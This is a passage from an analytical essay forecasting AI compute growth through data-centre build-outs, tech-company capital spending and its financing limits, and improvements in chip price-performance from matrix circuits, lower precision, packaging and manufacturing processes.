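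| Yearly growth in price-performance since 2024 | 1.42× | 1.2× |

The forecast for compute was about 8% too high, which is good for an 18-month forecast of a half-built site. The split between spending and price-performance was less accurate, because each unit of compute cost about 40% more than Nesov expected. Spending therefore had to grow faster to deliver nearly as much compute as forecast.

If these costs are right, price-performance at this scale has recently improved by about 20% a year, half the rate that Nesov assumed for the decades after 2028. At that rate, compute would grow faster than the economy but slower than Moore's law as soon as spending levelled off. The evidence is thin, though. The 20% figure comes from comparing Nesov's rough cost for 2024 with Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, and the two may not include the same items. Nesov puts the cost of the 2024 system at $4–5 billion,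 and across that range the result varies from 14% to 28% a year. Sellers may also be charging high prices because demand is strong, in which case some of the missing progress could come later, as margins fall.

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is larger than Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that it has 1.48 million H100-equivalents, about a third more than Nesov's path required for 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the site had cost $35.8 billion as of August, when it had 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or about $32,000 per unit, similar to Abilene. SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor, so none of the three can use its full capacity for training.

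Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold yearly growth in the record for a single site is close to Nesov's 3.55, but it rests on only ten observations. When Epoch AI's researchers randomly varied the capacities and dates to allow for errors, most of the resulting rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1. The data are therefore consistent with Nesov's rate, but also with considerably slower growth.

Nesov's 2028 system, the next step on the path, looks harder to reach on time. It needs about 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 5.1 million at that site in the last quarter of 2028, about a third of the requirement. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects another 4.2 million at a site in Shackelford County, Texas, at about the same time. OpenAI could in principle link the two sites for one training run, but developers rarely link separate campuses and have done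 so only at smaller scales.

Electricity gives a similar picture. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 1.75 gigawatts of planned power for computing at the New Mexico site. At the same efficiency, 15 million H100-equivalents would need about 5 gigawatts, while the largest planned site on the list, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, has less than 2.3. In the 2025 comments, Nesov thought 2 gigawatts was the more likely size for 2028, and that 5-gigawatt sites for a single company were more likely between 2029 and 2031.

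An OpenAI campus in Pike County, Ohio, could come close to that size. Its first phase will supply 4.25 gigawatts to computing equipment, with capacity arriving in stages from 2028, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026). At the New Mexico site's efficiency, that would support about 12 million H100-equivalents. The 15-million system therefore looks more likely to be delayed than never built.

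A delay would slow growth considerably, but not enough to bring it into the range. If the New Mexico site turns out to be the largest training system of late 2028, compute will have grown fivefold from Abilene in two years, or about 2.2-fold a year. Even if growth then fell immediately to 40% a year, it would average about 45% a year over the 25 years from late 2026.

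## How long spending on compute can outgrow the economy

Higher spending accounts for nearly two-thirds of the recent growth in new compute, so a forecast of slower growth depends heavily on when spending slows. Spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely, because its share of the economy can't exceed 100%. If spending grows by a factor of 1.7 in a year and the economy by a factor of 1.05, that share grows by a factor of 1.7 / 1.05, or about 1.62.

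This argument is valid but proves little. It sets no ceiling below 100% of the economy and doesn't establish when spending would reach one. It would apply equally to an economy growing much faster because of AI. It also leaves open whether spending would level off or collapse at the ceiling.

### What the largest buyers spent in 2026

Capital expenditure is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) had combined capital expenditure of $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a similar total from the companies' filings, $230.4 billion, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier.

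Spending roughly doubled on each of these counts, though the growth rate is less certain than the total. The Financial Times counted $207 billion for the same companies without Oracle, up only 83% from $113 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* ("Tech giants lost $900 billion in value because of AI"). Its year-ago figure for four companies is higher than the filings total for five, so the two counts must include different things, perhaps because they treat leased equipment differently. Spending by those four companies rose 93% over the first nine months of 2026, to $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report on the companies' finances.

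Understanding AI puts the five companies' capital expenditure at 1.33% of US GDP in 2025 and 2.3% in the first nine months of 2026. The 2.3% looks about right. Epoch AI equates $1 trillion with 3% of US GDP, which implies annual GDP of about $33 trillion. On that basis, the four companies' $496.7 billion is 2.0% of GDP over the nine months, and Oracle, which spent about $23 billion in the third quarter alone, accounts for most or all of the difference. By the third quarter, the five companies' spending had reached about 2.8% of GDP.

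These shares are only a rough guide to spending on AI chips. Amazon's planned $220 billion for 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, also pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Some of the money goes abroad. But the five-company total leaves out large buyers such as SpaceX, which planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026. Epoch AI expected worldwide AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output.

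### What analysts expect for 2027

Analysts expect the five companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Understanding AI. Other forecasts cover different groups of companies and differ widely on growth. Most of the forecasts below come from Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026), and the TrendForce forecast comes from Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* (2026).

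| Forecaster | Spending covered | 2027 total | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entext | AI investment | – | about 25% |
| Goldman Sachs | AI investment by the largest cloud companies | $1.2 trillion | 50% |
| TrendForce | nine American and Chinese companies | over $1.5 trillion | 60% |
| JPMorgan | all AI-related investment | $1.4 trillion | nearly 100% |

JPMorgan forecasts the highest growth rate for 2027 but expects spending to level off in 2028. It expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on data centres between 2027 and 2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year, the same as its figure for 2027. On that path, spending would peak at about 4% of US GDP and then shrink as a share of the economy as GDP grew. After inflation, spending would fall slightly every year.

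TrendForce has raised its growth forecast from 50% to 60%. SpaceX alone plans to increase its investment from $88.1 billion to $278 billion in 2027. The companies' plans therefore suggest at least one more year of fast growth, but growth after that is much less certain.

### Years until a ceiling

The time until spending reaches a given share of GDP depends on that share, the current share and how much faster spending grows than the economy.

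t = ln(ceiling share / current share) / ln(spending growth factor / GDP growth factor)

Epoch AI described the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure as growing steadily at 70% a year. If spending keeps growing at that rate while GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, spending would go from 2.3% to 10% of GDP in about three years (ln(10 / 2.3) / ln(1.7 / 1.05) = 1.47 / 0.48). Starting from the third quarter's 2.8%, it would take 2.6 years.

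| Ceiling (share of US GDP) | 25% growth | 50% growth | 70% growth | 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 10% | 8.4 years | 4.1 years | 3.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 12.4 years | 6.1 years | 4.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 50% | 17.7 years | 8.6 years | 6.4 years | 4.8 years |

When spending reaches its ceiling depends more on how fast it grows than on how high the ceiling is. At 70% growth, doubling the ceiling adds only 17 months, so we should expect growth at this rate to end by the early 2030s even if AI could absorb half of GDP. If growth slowed to 25%, as Entext forecasts for 2027, spending would reach a ceiling of 10% of GDP more than five years later.

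GDP growth matters less, unless it is extraordinarily fast. If GDP grew by 10% a year instead of 5%, spending would take 3.4 years to reach 10% of GDP. If GDP grew by 30% a year, it would take 5.5 years.

World output is arguably a better denominator than US GDP, because the companies sell AI and raise money worldwide. Starting from 1% of world output, spending would reach 10% in 4.8 years at 70% growth. But 10% of world output is about 30% of US GDP, so switching denominators also raises the ceiling.

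The formula also assumes that spending grows steadily and then stops growing abruptly. Growth would more likely slow as spending approached the ceiling, so spending would reach the ceiling later.

### The final share and the 25-year average

The year in which spending on compute reaches its maximum share of the economy hardly affects its average growth over 25 years. Total growth in spending depends only on how much the economy grows and on spending's share at the beginning and end. If the share rises from 2.3% to 10%, spending's growth factor over the 25 years is 4.3 times the economy's, whether the rise takes three years or ten.

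Spread over 25 years, a factor of 4.3 is only about 6% a year. Suppose the economy grows by 3% a year after inflation. Growth in new compute then averages less than the Moore's law rate only if price-performance improves by less than 1.414 / (1.03 × 1.06), or about 29% a year. The same calculation for other final shares gives:

| Share of US GDP after 25 years | Price-performance must improve by less than |
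|---|---|
| 1.15% (half the present share) | 41% a year |
| 2.3% (no change) | 37% a year |
| 5% | 33% a year |
| 10% | 29% a year |
| 20% | 26% a year |
| 50% | 21% a year |

The limit on price-performance changes much less than the ceiling does. The share in the last row is more than 40 times the share in the first, but the limit only halves. Someone who expects hardware to improve by 20% a year can therefore accept nearly any ceiling and still expect compute to grow more slowly than Moore's law. Someone who expects 40% can expect the same only if spending ends up at about half its present share, or a little more.

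### Railways and telecoms

Past investment booms are the main evidence on where the ceiling on spending might be. Understanding AI finds no 20th-century US precedent for infrastructure investment on this scale. AI investment is already much larger than the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme or the broadband boom that peaked in 2000. The only comparable case is arguably the railway boom after the Civil War.

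Capital expenditure by American telecom companies peaked at a little over 1% of GDP in 2000 and roughly halved within three years. British railway investment reached about 7% of national income in 1847, at the height of the railway mania, and had fallen by more than half by 1850. If the five companies' capital expenditure grew 70% a year, it would pass 7% of US GDP in a little over two years.

So a ceiling of 5% to 10% would be high by historical standards but has some precedent. No peacetime investment in a single technology has reached 20%.

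When these booms ended, spending fell, usually sharply, instead of holding its peak share of the economy, but it could later recover. American railway companies cut track-laying by more than two-thirds after the financial panic of 1873, then built nearly 13,000 miles in 1887, the most ever built in a year. By 1895 they were building fewer than 2,000 miles a year. A slump in the late 2020s would therefore be poor evidence that spending on AI had peaked for good.

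A slump also lowers long-run average growth less than it lowers growth in the years around it. If spending halved and then grew with the economy, new compute after 25 years would be half what it would have been without the slump. That would lower average growth from 41% a year to about 38%. A slump would affect installed compute sooner than it affected the railways, because track lasts for decades and AI chips last only three to six years.

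### Cash, debt and the bubble argument

Until 2026, the largest technology companies could pay for their AI investments out of profits, which was a common reason for thinking the boom was not a bubble. Understanding AI now considers that argument obsolete. In the third quarter, the five companies spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS Intelligence, and only Microsoft covered its spending.

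CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow (operating cash minus capital expenditure) turned negative in the second quarter for the first time in its 22 years on the stock market. The shortfall grew to $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Amazon (2026) reported a shortfall of $42.4 billion over twelve months, after a surplus of $14.8 billion in the previous twelve.

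The companies have made up the difference by borrowing, selling shares and returning less money to shareholders. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion in equity in June (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. AI companies sold or priced more than $300 billion in equity during 2026.

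The companies' spending now depends on what lenders and investors are willing to provide, but this doesn't mean they are close to insolvency. Alphabet's shortfall included a $5.2 billion payment for a European fine, and it ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026).

A simple projection suggests that spending growth of 70% a year could run into a financing limit within about two years, well before spending reached 10% of GDP. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $496.7 billion over the first nine months of 2026, almost exactly the $498 billion their operations generated. Their operating cash had grown by 24% in a year. If it continues to grow at that rate and spending grows by 70%, the four companies would need about $300 billion of outside money in the first year and nearly $900 billion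 in the second. JPMorgan expects all AI-focused companies together to borrow roughly $550 billion in 2027 and thinks debt markets are approaching their limits at that scale.

If the companies could spend only their operating cash, their spending would grow by 24% a year for as long as that cash kept growing at the same rate. With price-performance improving by 40% a year, new compute would still grow by about 70% a year after inflation. Reaching the limit of their own cash would therefore slow compute growth a great deal but leave it above the intermediate range.

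Investors have become more reluctant to fund AI spending. OpenAI's latest funding round raised $11 billion of the $30 billion the company had hoped for. In a Bank of America survey of fund managers in November 2026, 52% expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects most of the large companies to be able to take on more debt. But it warns that higher financing costs could eventually restrain spending if cash keeps lagging behind investment, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026).

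The main reply to the bubble argument is that revenue has grown faster than investment. The research firm Exponential View estimates that AI revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times the level a year earlier. That was about 37% of the five companies' annualised capital expenditure, up from about 19%. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $81 billion between January and October. OpenAI's was close to $70 billion by late September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* (2026).

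The $345 billion figure probably has a broad scope. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) notes that in June, Exponential View put the generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year after removing double counting. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make up most of that market, added only about $45 billion between August and October, so their growth can't explain a doubling of the total. Annualised revenue is also an unreliable measure, because it is often one month's sales multiplied by 12. Even so, actual quarterly sales at Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses grew by 39% and 103% in a year, so the growth in demand is real.

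Once investment levels off, annual revenue has to exceed annual investment for the industry to make money, because companies must keep replacing old chips and also pay for electricity and staff. If investment levelled off at JPMorgan's $1.4 trillion, revenue would have to quadruple to match it. That would take about a year at the current growth rate, but almost six years at 2% a month, the rate Exponential View considers enough for Anthropic to cover its costs through 2030.

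Some signs suggest that revenue growth could slow. Among 85,000 business customers of the payments company Ramp, the share paying for Anthropic's services has barely grown since July, and OpenAI's share has been flat since mid-2025. But customers who paid Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later. In a PYMNTS Intelligence survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, none planned to cut their AI budget.

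The revenue figures make an imminent collapse less likely, but spending on compute still can't outgrow the economy forever, because revenue can't either. According to You and Bye, if OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling their revenue every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, and argue that growth will either slow within that time or transform the economy.

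### If AI replaces paid labour

AI might do much of the work that people are now paid for. If it does, past booms in railways and telephone networks would be a poor guide to how high spending on compute can go, because those technologies each mostly did one kind of job. Employees' pay is about half of GDP in the United States, so the potential market for AI is far larger than the market for transport or communications.

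However, the share of GDP that goes to compute would be much smaller than the share of work that AI does. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of paid work, worth 10% of GDP at current wages. Competition between AI companies would probably push the price below what the workers earned. If customers pay half as much, AI revenue is 5% of GDP. If the companies spend half of that on hardware and data centres, investment is 2.5% of GDP. That is close to the present level, so companies may already be investing on the assumption that AI will replace a substantial amount of labour.

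The same assumptions give a ceiling of about 6% if AI does half of all paid work and 12.5% if it does all of it. The ceiling would reach 50% only if AI did all paid work at full human wages and companies spent all their revenue on compute. Lower prices could also lead customers to buy far more AI work than people ever supplied, which would raise these figures. A ceiling above 10% is therefore possible, but only if AI takes over most paid work or creates a great deal of new demand.

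A high ceiling on compute spending would also prolong the boom less than the size of the labour market suggests. Raising the ceiling from 10% to 50% of GDP adds only about 3.3 years of growth at 70% a year. Spending could keep growing that fast for decades only if AI sped up the growth of the economy itself. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about the leading laboratories. Once they use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require investment to more than double annually, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

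## How fast chips are getting cheaper per operation

If spending on AI hardware keeps its present share of the economy for the next 25 years, new compute will grow more slowly than Moore's law only if price-performance improves by less than 37% a year. If that share rises to 10% of US GDP, the limit is 29%. Most published estimates of past progress are between 30% and 50% a year, so the forecast will probably hold only if hardware progress slows. The main reason to expect a slowdown is that much of the past gain came from changes that chip designers can make only once.

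### Density, speed, price and power

The transistor density of AI chips has grown at a very different rate from their operations per second. When Epoch AI compared graphics chips with Moore's law, it assumed that doubling the density also doubles the operations per second.

Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, has grown more slowly than the number per chip, because chips have become larger. In the 51 years from Intel's 4004 to the H100, the number of transistors per chip doubled 25 times, but the area grew from 12 to 814 square millimetres, so density doubled only 19 times, or once every 2.7 years (29% a year). From Nvidia's P100 of 2016 to the H100 of 2022, density rose from 25 million to 98 million per square millimetre, or 24% a year. Chips can no longer gain many transistors by getting larger, because a lithography machine prints at most about 850 square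 millimetres in one exposure.

Speed has risen much faster than density. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collects specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. Their peak speed with 16-bit numbers grew by 62% a year. Epoch AI gives 36%, largely because it tracks ordinary circuits and the newer matrix circuits separately, so its trend leaves out the jump in speed from one to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine them because both share the limited space on the chip. Epoch AI also covers many other makers, including some whose chips few people use.

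Speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed itself, because release prices rose 15% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 41% a year, which is roughly 44% after adjusting for inflation. They could find prices for only about two-thirds of the chips, and large customers negotiate their own prices.

Estimates of how fast chips' energy efficiency is improving range from 26% to 40% a year. Epoch AI reports a gain of 40% a year for leading chips, but the doubling time it gives alongside, 2.7 years, is equivalent to only 29% a year. Its example, a B200 doing three times as much per watt as the A100 from four years earlier, works out at 32%. The 40% figure does match Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which gives a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a doubling time of three years for machine-learning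 chips, or 26% a year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Chips covered |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 24% | P100 to H100 |
| 16-bit speed per chip | 36% | many makers (Epoch AI) |
| 16-bit speed per chip | 62% | Nvidia data-centre chips (Del Sozzo and colleagues) |
| 16-bit speed per dollar, before inflation | 41% | the same |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 55% | Nvidia's fastest chip of each year (the same study) |
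| Moore's law rate | 41% | reference |

### What buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

A list of new chips shows what buyers could have bought. In August 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of what they did buy, using sales and prices for 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total performance of all the chips sold by the total spent on them:

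price-performance = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

The average weights each chip by its share of the quarter's spending, so Nvidia's chips dominate it and a cheap but rare chip hardly affects it.

On this measure, price-performance improved by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI still gave 49% as its current figure in November 2026. The interval includes the Moore's law rate of 41%, so price-performance may have improved either faster or slower than Moore's law.

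Progress was also uneven. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on the H100. It then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell chips. Over the full two and three-quarter years, it rose about 2.5-fold, from 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, or 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper because growth was slow at both ends and fast in the middle. The period covers little more than one change of chip generation, so a different starting or ending date could change the estimate considerably.

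Epoch AI's earlier estimate was 37% a year. Epoch AI apparently got it by comparing leading data-centre chips, pricing each at one-eighth of an eight-chip server. That price includes a share of the rest of the server, and the comparison gives no extra weight to chips that sold well. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave a lower figure. In Epoch AI's current overview of AI chips, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is growth of 32% a year. The 49% figure doesn't show that progress has sped up from 37%, because the two estimates measure different prices over different periods.

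The August study finds a higher level of price-performance partly because Epoch AI prices the chips Google and Amazon design at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, without the profit that Nvidia's customers pay. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and about 2.5 times as much as the average purchase at the end of 2025. If every buyer could switch to such chips at cost, the one-time gain would equal a little over two years of progress at 49% a year. Epoch AI also keeps the price of most chips constant after launch, which lowers measured price-performance because it misses later discounts.

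The August study also leaves out servers, networking, buildings and power equipment, which may explain why the comparison between the 2024 training systems and OpenAI's Abilene site showed progress of only about 20% a year. At the low end of Nesov's estimate, a 2024 system cost $45,000 per H100, including about $28,000 for the chip at Epoch AI's prices. Abilene cost about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, including about $15,000 for chips if they cost as much as the GB200, an early Blackwell chip. On that assumption, the chip cost per unit of compute nearly halved in two years, while the cost of everything else fell only from $17,000 to $16,000.

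These figures are rough, but they suggest that costs other than chips will slow future progress. Suppose chips make up half the cost of a data centre and their performance per dollar improves by 40% a year, while other costs per unit of compute don't fall at all. Compute per dollar for the whole data centre then rises by only 17% in the first year (1 / (0.5 / 1.4 + 0.5) = 1.17), and by less each year after that as chips become a smaller share of the cost. A forecast that starts from total capital expenditure should use this slower rate.

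### Memory has improved more slowly

A chip can't process data until it arrives from memory. The size and bandwidth (data delivered per second) of the memory attached to Nvidia's data-centre chips grew by only about 23% a year between 2007 and 2025, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* puts the growth of both at 19% a year, a doubling every four years.

As a result, chips have to do more and more arithmetic on each piece of data to run at full speed. The P100 could perform about 29 operations in 16-bit arithmetic for every byte it read from memory, and the H100 can perform about 300. Training usually reuses each number often enough to run such a chip at full speed, but generating an answer for one user does not, because the chip has to read all the parameters the model uses for every new token. Serving many users at once helps, up to a point, because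 the chip can reuse the parameters it reads across users.

Memory bandwidth per dollar improved by less than 8% a year before adjusting for inflation, while 16-bit computing speed per dollar improved by 41%. Nvidia more than doubled bandwidth at once in 2016 by switching to high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips beside the processor, but the new memory was also expensive. The current shortage of memory chips could widen the gap.

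For work that depends on memory bandwidth, price-performance has improved for decades at a rate near the bottom of the intermediate range. Agentic inference capacity still grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, partly because newer systems connect many chips closely enough to share their memory. Better connections can compensate for slow memory for a while, but they don't lower the price of memory.

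### Where the gains came from

The change from the P100 to the H100 shows how little of the progress came from denser transistors. Epoch AI's table of chip speeds allows most of the following comparison:

| Chip and method | Operations per second | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| P100, ordinary circuits, 16-bit | 1.9 × 10^13 | – |
| H100, ordinary circuits, 16-bit | 1.3 × 10^14 | 6.8× |
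| H100, matrix circuits, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | 7.6× |
| H100, matrix circuits, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 2× |

Together these steps make the H100 about 104 times as fast. It cost six times as much, so it provided about 17 times as many operations per dollar, which matches Epoch AI's figure for these two chips.

The 6.8-fold gain in the ordinary circuits is not much more than the 5.2-fold rise in the number of transistors, and barely more than the rise in price. A customer who could use neither matrix circuits nor 8-bit numbers would have received only about 15% more performance per dollar after six years. This figure understates the progress in manufacturing, since Nvidia could charge so much only because other customers wanted the gains from those two features.

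Matrix circuits, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, multiply grids of numbers very efficiently. An ordinary core has to fetch an instruction each time it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Each of the first tensor cores, in 2017, did 64 of these steps in a single clock cycle by multiplying two four-by-four grids and adding a third. The chip therefore spent much less of its area and energy on fetching instructions and moving numbers. Later versions handle larger grids.

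Designers can keep improving matrix circuits, but they can't repeat the switch from general circuits to specialised ones. Once nearly all of an AI model's arithmetic runs on matrix circuits, designers can enlarge them only by taking space from something else. Nvidia has already taken some from the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need but AI models don't. Its B300 of 2025 has very few of these circuits, and AMD's competing chip is about 63 times faster at 64-bit calculations.

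Another trick, called sparsity, doubles the speed of matrix circuits by skipping zeros when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Counting it raises growth in speed per dollar from 41% to 50% a year, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. But many models don't have that pattern of zeros, and the doubling is another one-time gain.

Packaging, or combining pieces of silicon into a finished chip, is easier to repeat. A B300 contains two pieces of silicon, each close to the maximum size, with a fast link between them. It performs 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so each piece is only about 1.26 times as fast as an H100 after three years, a gain of 8% a year. Nvidia made both chips with versions of the same manufacturing process, so a period that includes a new process would show a larger gain.

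Nvidia could put four or eight pieces of silicon in one package, but it would have to pay for each of them. Packaging saves some money because a defect ruins less silicon when the pieces are smaller, and because short links between pieces use less energy than long ones. But it raises performance per chip much more than performance per dollar.

### How lower precision runs out

AI models tolerate rough numbers surprisingly well, and a circuit that handles shorter numbers is smaller and needs less data from memory. Halving the number of bits therefore roughly doubles the operations per second. For an idealised chip that performs 1 unit of work per second with 16-bit numbers:

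| Bits per number | Values a number can take | Operations per second | Operations × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 256 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 16 |

Going from 16 bits per number to 4 makes a chip four times as fast. Spread over eight years, as it was at Nvidia between 2016 and 2024, this adds 19% a year to the growth in speed. At most two halvings then remain, from 4 bits to 2 and from 2 to 1. Even if AI models could work entirely with single bits, this last fourfold gain would add less than 6% a year over 25 years.

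The practical limit is probably closer. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so current formats give each small block of numbers a shared scale factor, which requires extra bits and computation. Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to shrink numbers further. Researchers have trained some models with parameters of fewer than two bits, but these models usually keep higher precision in other parts of the calculation.

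A growth rate that ignores precision can therefore be misleading. Nvidia claims a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, sometimes called Huang's law after its chief executive, but it is comparing 16-bit operations on the P100 with 4-bit operations on the B200 and assuming sparsity. Shorter numbers account for a factor of four and sparsity for a factor of two. Without them the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year, and comes mostly from matrix circuits and the B200's second piece of silicon.

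Epoch AI's August study avoids much of this problem by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, as in the last column of the table. A chip that merely swaps 16-bit operations for twice as many 8-bit ones scores no higher on this measure.

However, lower precision still raises the measure when halving the number of bits more than doubles a chip's speed. The B300's 4-bit speed is about three times its 8-bit speed, because Nvidia devoted extra circuitry to 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI says the GB300, which contains the same processor, has roughly 200 times the P100's performance. That figure fits only if it includes the 4-bit speed, since the ratio at 16 bits is about 130. Refitting the quarterly data with the GB300 at its 16-bit speed lowers growth in price-performance from 49% to about 40% a year. Whether the extra performance should count depends on how much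 AI work can use 4-bit numbers.

### Heat and the limits of physics

Until about 2005, smaller transistors were better in nearly every way. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is the electrical capacitance it has to charge, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. If every dimension shrinks to 70%, capacitance and voltage fall to 70% and the frequency can rise by 43%. Power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49 of what it was. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so a chip of the same size can run 43% faster without using more power.

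This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended when voltages could no longer fall, because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are off. With voltage and frequency fixed, the same shrink cuts the power per transistor only to 70% of its previous level, so a chip with twice as many transistors draws 40% more power. The power draw of Nvidia's fastest data-centre chips rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Higher power makes chips harder to cool and means that energy efficiency increasingly determines how fast they can run.

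Chips are still far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations a second per watt, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^-13 joules, or 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

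An operation involves many bits, so the real gap is smaller. If each operation erases about 1,000 bits, the H100 uses 250,000 times the minimum energy. Closing that gap would take 18 doublings of efficiency, or nearly 50 years at 30% a year.

The limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips, is much closer. A CMOS transistor needs enough voltage to distinguish a one from a zero reliably, and each signal has to charge the wire that carries it. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that efficiency could rise about 200-fold from its level at the time. It would reach that limit by about 2039 if it grew 40% a year, and by about 2043 if it grew 30%. The estimate is uncertain, and progress would probably slow well before reaching the limit.

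Energy efficiency and price-performance have improved together. According to Epoch AI, the power drawn by a dollar's worth of AI chips has stayed roughly flat. If efficiency stopped improving, price-performance could keep rising only if each dollar bought chips that drew more and more electricity.

### Wafer prices and the next manufacturing processes

Transistors used to get cheaper with every new process, because makers fitted more of them on a wafer, the disc of silicon from which they cut chips, and the wafer cost only slightly more. This fall in cost has nearly stopped. *AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020) estimated that TSMC's customers paid about $4,000 for a wafer made with the P100's process generation and about $17,000 for one made with the H100's. The wafer price rose 4.3-fold and transistor density 3.9-fold, so each transistor cost slightly more in the newer chip. Press reports put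 the price of a wafer made with N2, TSMC's latest process, at around $30,000.

Expensive wafers have so far had little effect on what AI companies pay for chips. About 60 H100s fit on one wafer, so the wafer adds less than $300 to the cost of each chip, or less than $600 if half are defective. The finished chip sold for about $30,000. Memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit make up far more of that price than the wafer does. Wafer prices matter mainly as a sign that buyers can no longer expect cheaper transistors to drive progress, as they could in Moore's time.

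TSMC's plans suggest steady but modest gains. The company began volume production of N2 in late 2025 and promises 25–30% lower power at the same speed and about 15% higher density than its previous 3-nanometre process. It plans to introduce A14 in 2028 and promises another 25–30% reduction in power and about 20% higher density.

Over the five years from the improved 3-nanometre process of 2023 to A14, density rises by 38%, or about 7% a year, while energy efficiency improves by 12% to 15% a year. AI chips have some room to catch up, since Blackwell still uses the 5-nanometre generation. But even if chip makers meet their schedules, new processes will deliver less than half of the progress needed to match the Moore's law rate. The rest has to come from better designs, packaging, memory or prices.

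### Moore's law has been declared dead before

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improved by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had declared Moore's law dead in September 2022. Much of the gain came from Nvidia's chips. Computing has kept improving quickly in the 20 years since Dennard scaling ended. All the chips that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied appeared in that period, and the speed of Nvidia's top chips grew by 69% a year, only a little more slowly than that of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s.

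One-time gains have also arrived steadily. Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, matrix circuits in 2017, sparsity in 2020, 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in 2022, and both 4-bit arithmetic and the two-piece design in 2024. At any point in that period, a forecaster who counted only the improvements already in use would have predicted a slowdown too early.

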